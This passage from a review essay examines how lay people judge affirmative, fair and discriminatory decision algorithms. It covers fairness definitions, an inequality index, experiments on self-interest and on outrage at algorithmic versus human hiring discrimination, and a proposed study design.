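| Similar people have equal chances ("fair" in the hiring and bail experiments) | Conditional parity | Who counts as similar |
| Nobody looks at the group label | Group-blindness | Whether other inputs reveal the group |
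| Groups get equal results | Demographic parity | Whether the right people in each group benefit |
| Groups suffer equal rates of mistakes | Equalized odds | Whether to reduce existing gaps between groups |
| A score means the same for everyone | Calibration | How decision-makers use the score |
| People get rewards in proportion to merit | Calibrated fairness | How to measure merit |
| Disadvantaged groups have an advantage over similar people (affirmative) | None, but it violates conditional parity | Which groups are disadvantaged |
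| Privileged groups have an advantage over similar people (discriminatory) | None, but it violates conditional parity | Which groups are privileged |

Affirmative and discriminatory algorithms look the same in the middle column because most of the definitions are equations between groups. Swapping A and B in the formula for demographic parity or equalized odds doesn't change the equation. In the worked hiring example, lowering the cut-off for B meant accepting 90% of B's qualified applicants and 80% of A's. If the rates were 90% for the privileged group and 80% for the disadvantaged group, the gap under equal opportunity would still be 10 points. An auditor can record which group was favoured, but has to make a judgement about history to decide whether the algorithm is affirmative or discriminatory.

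The same symmetry limits what Srivastava and colleagues could find. They measured how unequal each algorithm was with an index,

E = 1/(2n) × the sum over groups of [(b/μ)² − 1],

where n is the number of groups, b is each group's rate (for demographic parity, the share of the group that the algorithm flags) and μ is the average of those rates. Suppose an algorithm flags 80% of Black defendants and 20% of white ones. The average is 50%, so

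E = ¼ × [(1.6² − 1) + (0.4² − 1)] = 0.18.

An algorithm that flags 20% of Black defendants and 80% of white ones also scores 0.18. If a worker thought the first algorithm much worse than the second, the program couldn't distinguish that worker's choices from random ones. The 80% who matched demographic parity could include many people who care which group loses, but the experiment couldn't detect them. The loan experiment by Saxena and colleagues could detect such people because it compared ratings when the Black applicant was stronger with ratings when the white applicant was stronger.

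Demographic parity may seem to favour disadvantaged groups, since people usually use it to argue for those groups. In the worked example, a supporter of equal results would call the lower cut-off for B fair, while a lay reader who compares applicants with the same score would call it affirmative.

But demographic parity helps whichever group has the lower selection rate. If the disadvantaged group had more high scorers, an employer who wanted equal rates would have to lower the cut-off for the privileged group, and the same lay reader would now call the algorithm discriminatory. The employer could also reach parity in the original example by raising the cut-off for A until only 38 applicants from each group were accepted. Twelve people from A would lose their interviews, and nobody from B would gain one. Supporters of affirmative algorithms might not want this.

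People must also agree on which decision is the good one. In the child welfare interviews, one participant wanted the tool to prioritise people of colour over white people, because they thought a fair system should direct help to those who need it. But a flag from this tool can lead to an investigation, and sometimes to a child being removed. Flagging more Black families is therefore affirmative if investigations help children, but discriminatory if they mainly burden families.

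Lima and colleagues may already have better evidence of how lay people make these distinctions. They asked participants to explain in their own words what affirmative, fair and discriminatory algorithms are. Their paper doesn't report the answers, and no later analysis seems to have appeared, but they have posted the data from the experiments online. If the data include these answers, a researcher could count how many people define "fair" as equal chances for similar people, as equal results, or as ignoring the group. The definitions of "affirmative" would need more careful interpretation because some participants were probably guessing what the word meant. The descriptions of the algorithms never used it, and each participant had read about one kind of algorithm at most.

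## Whether personal stake or a machine decision-maker matters

People who rate an affirmative algorithm poorly may object to group preferences on principle, or doubt that the favoured group has a claim to one. More simply, they may expect to lose out themselves, or they may dislike having a machine decide but accept the same preference from a human recruiter.

### Whether people go easier on bias that helps them

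*How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) tested the role of self-interest using bank loans. In the first of two experiments, 594 people imagined applying for a large loan that an algorithm would decide on. They saw what percentage of each group had mistakenly been given loans they couldn't repay. With the unbiased algorithm, this was about 8% for both men and women. A second version favoured men, with 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women. A third favoured married people over single people by the same margin. The second experiment, with 394 people, dropped the third version and widened the gap between men and women to 12.8% against 4.2%.

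Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups, and how permissible it was for the algorithm to make these decisions.

| | Disadvantages groups: men | Disadvantages groups: women | Permissible: men | Permissible: women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Unbiased | 4.49 | 5.00 | 3.97 | 3.71 |
| Favours men | 5.20 | 5.06 | 3.78 | 3.48 |
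| Favours married people | 4.90 | 5.47 | 3.93 | 3.65 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Unbiased | 4.20 | 4.65 | 3.68 | 3.50 |
| Favours men | 5.24 | 5.28 | 3.43 | 3.31 |

In both experiments, women and men gave the algorithm that favoured men nearly the same rating for discrimination, whereas self-interest would have led women to judge it more harshly. Single people rated the algorithm that favoured married people as more discriminatory than married people did (5.32 against 4.98), but the difference was not significant.

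Permissibility is the better test, because a man can admit that an algorithm disadvantages women and still be glad of it. Both men and women hardly lowered their permissibility ratings when the algorithm was biased towards men. Ratings fell by 0.19 points among men and 0.23 among women in the first experiment, and by 0.25 and 0.19 in the second. The small drop among men is therefore weak evidence for Utz's view that men showed a subtle bias of this kind, noticing the discrimination but hardly lowering their ratings. Among people in the second experiment who correctly recalled how the algorithm treated men and women, ratings fell by 0.64 points among men and 0.26 among women. If self-interest mattered, the drop should have been smaller among men, although this difference could be due to chance.

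Participants also objected to bias against groups that aren't historically disadvantaged. On average, they found bias against single people as discriminatory as bias against women, and women found it more so. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, because many people misread the figures. Of those who saw the algorithm that favoured men in the first experiment, 47% realised that it did and 29% thought it favoured women. Only a third of those who saw the marital version identified the favoured group. Participants may not have thought that giving people loans they can't repay favours them.

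### When people receive a result of their own

Self-interest is much easier to find when people have something to gain or lose. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each of the 579 workers then received a random pass or fail, believing the algorithm had examined their record. Half had seen that the algorithm's error rates were similar for every group, and the other half that they were very unequal, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women.

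Workers rated the algorithm's fairness 1.03 points lower on a seven-point scale when they failed, but only 0.40 points lower when its error rates were unequal. The drop after failing could be partly reasonable, since a good worker who fails has evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also rated it as fairer when they passed. A pass was the surprising result for them, so self-interest explains their ratings better than concern for accuracy does.

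The same workers showed little sign of defending their group. Women did not react detectably more than men to an error rate four times as high for women. They reacted an estimated 0.10 points less, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 points less to 0.4 points more. However, the table didn't separate mistaken passes from mistaken fails, so women couldn't be sure that the errors hurt them.

In the hiring experiment, participants had nothing at stake and rated the fair algorithm 1.22 points higher than the affirmative one. Failing lowers ratings by nearly as much, so someone who has just lost an interview may rate even a fair algorithm about as badly as an uninvolved reader rates an affirmative one.

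### Politics and experience of the courts

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tested group interest in their bail survey, which asked 329 Americans how fair it was to use each of eight pieces of information about a defendant. They thought women might object most to the use of gender, people of colour to race, and younger people to age, since using these can raise the risk scores of people like them. None of these predictions held. The test for race was weak, though, because almost everyone disliked its use. The average rating was about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left people of colour little room to rate it lower than White people did.

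Politics mattered more. Each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale raised the average fairness rating by 0.24 points, or about one point between the extremes. The gap was widest for juvenile records. But people across the political spectrum ranked the eight pieces of information in much the same order, with the current charge near the top and race at the bottom.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that the 15% of respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points less fair than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points less fair, perhaps because they had seen how an old record can harm a defendant. But the analysis tested whether each of ten respondent characteristics was related to the ratings of eight pieces of information. Leaving politics aside, 3 of the 72 relationships were significant at the 5% level, about as many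 as chance would produce. Serving on a jury or working in law made no detectable difference.

Participants of colour rated the affirmative bail algorithm higher than White participants did, but Lima and colleagues detected no such difference for hiring. Self-interest could explain the bail result, but it should then have produced a larger difference for hiring, because far more people apply for jobs than for bail.

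### Anger at people and at machines

People may suspect that a recruiter who keeps marking women down dislikes women, but it is harder to suspect this of an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) therefore predicted that people would be less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and tested this in eight studies.

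In the central experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had found that the first stage of screening gave women lower ratings than men. Half of the participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and half that it was a self-learning algorithm. Outrage averaged 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm on a scale from 0 to 100.

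The averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart (d = 0.42). If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about the human would be angrier about 62% of the time. The first 240 participants showed no significant difference, so the researchers registered a larger sample and continued the study. Checking the data early makes a false positive more likely, but the final difference is much too clear for that to explain it.

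The same team repeated the comparison five times, for discrimination by race, age and gender, and found effects from d = 0.26 to d = 0.80. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of this range, because the smallest estimate came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, while the largest came from only 122 people, the smallest sample. The team found a gap of d = 0.34 among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms. The gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain it.

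In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged by the algorithm than by the human. The difference was smaller among women and only borderline significant. Personal stake may therefore affect how readily people excuse a machine, but this result is exploratory.

#### Whether perceived prejudice explains the difference

Participants in the central experiment rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the human (59 versus 75 out of 100), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. That doesn't show that perceived prejudice caused the outrage, so Bigman and colleagues tried to change how prejudiced the algorithm seemed.

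In one experiment, researchers varied who had programmed the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, about the same as for a human discriminator (5.85), but 4.96 when it came from a company founded and run by women. Wang and colleagues similarly found that unequal error rates lowered their algorithm's fairness rating by about one point when an outside company had built it, and by almost nothing when the organisation's own staff had. They suggest that workers assumed an in-house team had good reasons.

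Another experiment fits the theory poorly. Describing the algorithm as human-like, with its own tastes and opinions, raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 but left outrage at 52. Bigman and colleagues argue that people also trust and forgive human-like machines more, which cancelled any effect on outrage. This is possible, but they offered the explanation only after their prediction had failed.

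The weaker outrage at discrimination by machines also doesn't reliably extend to the company using them. When participants rated their outrage at the company before and after learning of the discrimination, it rose by 41 points if the company used an algorithm and by 49 if it used a human. But participants were already more outraged at the company using the algorithm before they learned of the discrimination. Their final ratings were 65 for that company and 60 for the one using a human, which was not a significant difference.

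Male participants in a further study were less willing to hold the company liable for intentional discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was (49 versus 67 out of 100). They had just read that liability required discriminatory intent, so they may only have been applying that rule. They were not asked about disparate impact.

#### When the screener favours women

The experiment that came closest to testing an affirmative algorithm had 211 participants. Each read about two companies, one where a person screened job applicants and one where an algorithm did. Some participants read that both screeners rated women lower than men and both companies hired unusually few women, while others read that both screeners rated women higher and both companies hired unusually many. Participants gave each company two scores from 0 to 100, one positive (such as whether it deserved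 praise) and one negative (such as whether it deserved blame).

| | Human screener | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women rated higher: positive score | 50.8 | 41.9 |
| Women rated higher: negative score | 20.2 | 28.2 |
| Women rated lower: positive score | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Women rated lower: negative score | 59.7 | 54.4 |

Companies got less credit for favouring women when they used an algorithm, as Bigman and colleagues had predicted, but unexpectedly they also got more blame. The algorithm's lack of a motive can explain the weaker praise but not the stronger blame, so some participants probably just disliked having an algorithm screen applicants. Utz cites ten studies by Yalcin and co-authors that found a related pattern. People thought better of a company when they got good news from a human rather than an algorithm, but the source made no difference when the news was bad.

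Each company's overall score is its positive score minus its negative score. With a human screener, the overall score was 30.6 when the screener favoured women and −45.3 when the screener marked them down, a gap of 75.9 points. With an algorithm, the scores were 13.7 and −40.1, a gap of 53.8. Using an algorithm therefore reduced the gap by about 30%, mostly because favouring women was less popular when an algorithm did it.

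If the same 30% reduction occurred in the hiring and bail experiments, people would distinguish more sharply between affirmative and discriminatory human recruiters than they did between the two algorithms. But a reduction of that size would not explain why White participants rated the two bail algorithms almost identically.

The vignette is also an imperfect test of affirmative treatment. It described the companies that hired many women as in the top 5% for "gender equality", which presents the preference as an achievement. And it gave no indication that the men and women had similar qualifications, so readers could assume the women deserved their higher ratings.

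### Race and human employers

The decision-makers in Kuhn and Osaki's vignettes are all human, so the results show which disagreements exist without machines. The 642 American respondents read about an employer choosing between a Black and a White applicant with equally good résumés, interviews and references. In some versions a White employer rejected the Black applicant, and in others a Black employer rejected the White one. The employer acted on his own discomfort with the applicant's race, his customers' dislike of it, a neighbour's complaints about workers of that race, or reliable statistics from other businesses. Respondents rated the decision from −3 (very unfair) to 3 (very fair).

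On average, respondents rated discrimination against Black applicants about half a point less fair than discrimination against White applicants. White respondents did too, the opposite of what loyalty to one's own group would predict. The difference came from moderates and liberals. Conservatives rated both kinds of discrimination about equally, and as slightly more fair than unfair. The most conservative participants in the hiring experiment also rated the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms about the same, so that part of the political disagreement doesn't depend on a machine making the decision.

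Kuhn and Osaki divide the respondents into two groups of nearly equal size. The first group consists of all the conservatives, plus the moderates and liberals who thought Black people had at least as much economic opportunity as White people. This group tolerated discrimination whoever the victim was, and often defended it by saying that a business must survive or that owners may hire whom they like. The second group, the remaining moderates and liberals, objected to all the discrimination, but more strongly when the victim was Black. Kuhn and Osaki chose this division after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

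Both groups applied what Kuhn and Osaki call race-blind rules, meaning they judged an employer's reasons the same way whatever the victim's race. Employers who acted on personal distaste or a neighbour's gossip scored lower than those who acted on customers' wishes or good statistics, by 0.95 points when the victim was White and 0.90 when the victim was Black. Applying race-blind rules is different from wanting employers to be group-blind, and members of the first group did apply the same rules to both races while accepting employers who openly used race.

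Beliefs about disadvantage explained less than one might expect. Conservatives who thought Black people had much less opportunity still rated discrimination against them at about +0.5 on average, and recognising this disadvantage did not lead them to judge the employer more harshly.

Two thirds of the respondents judged cases with victims of both races. Members of the second group judged discrimination against a Black applicant less harshly if they had already judged a case with a White victim. Kuhn and Osaki infer that these respondents wanted to seem even-handed, and estimate that this mattered to them about as much as their concern for the disadvantaged group. Liberals who rated an affirmative and a discriminatory algorithm side by side might do the same.

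### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments has both a person and an algorithm apply the same affirmative policy. In Kuhn and Osaki's study, Black employers favour Black applicants because they dislike White workers or because it is profitable, never to make up for past wrongs.

A direct test of whether a machine decision-maker matters would use at least six versions of one hiring story. In each version, either a human recruiter or an algorithm would favour applicants from a disadvantaged group, favour applicants from a privileged group, or treat similar applicants alike. The equal-treatment versions are needed because people may dislike a hiring algorithm even if it favours no group. Without them, that dislike would look like opposition to affirmative algorithms.

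The hardest part of comparing a recruiter with an algorithm is keeping the motive the same. Readers will assume that a recruiter favours a group intentionally and that an algorithm doesn't. One solution is to have the company set the policy in both versions of the story, for example by ordering five extra points for each applicant from the group. The recruiter adds the points in one version, and the software adds them in the other. The story should also give the same number of applicants in both versions, since people may expect an algorithm to affect many more applicants than a recruiter could.

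The study would have to be large. Suppose that an algorithm shrinks the gap between the affirmative and discriminatory versions by 30%, as it did for the companies above. The gap of 0.90 points in the hiring experiment would then correspond to a gap of about 1.27 for human recruiters, and the study would have to detect the difference of 0.37. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, an 80% chance of detecting it requires

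n = (2.8 × 1.6 × √4 ÷ 0.37)² ≈ 590 people per version,

or about 3,500 people for all six. The hiring experiment had about 150 per version.

The researchers could also measure self-interest by using Wang and colleagues' method of randomly accepting or rejecting each participant. Participants would need to know whether they belonged to the favoured group. A rejected man who learns that the software gave women five extra points has a personal reason to object, and the researchers could compare his rating with that of a man who got the interview anyway.
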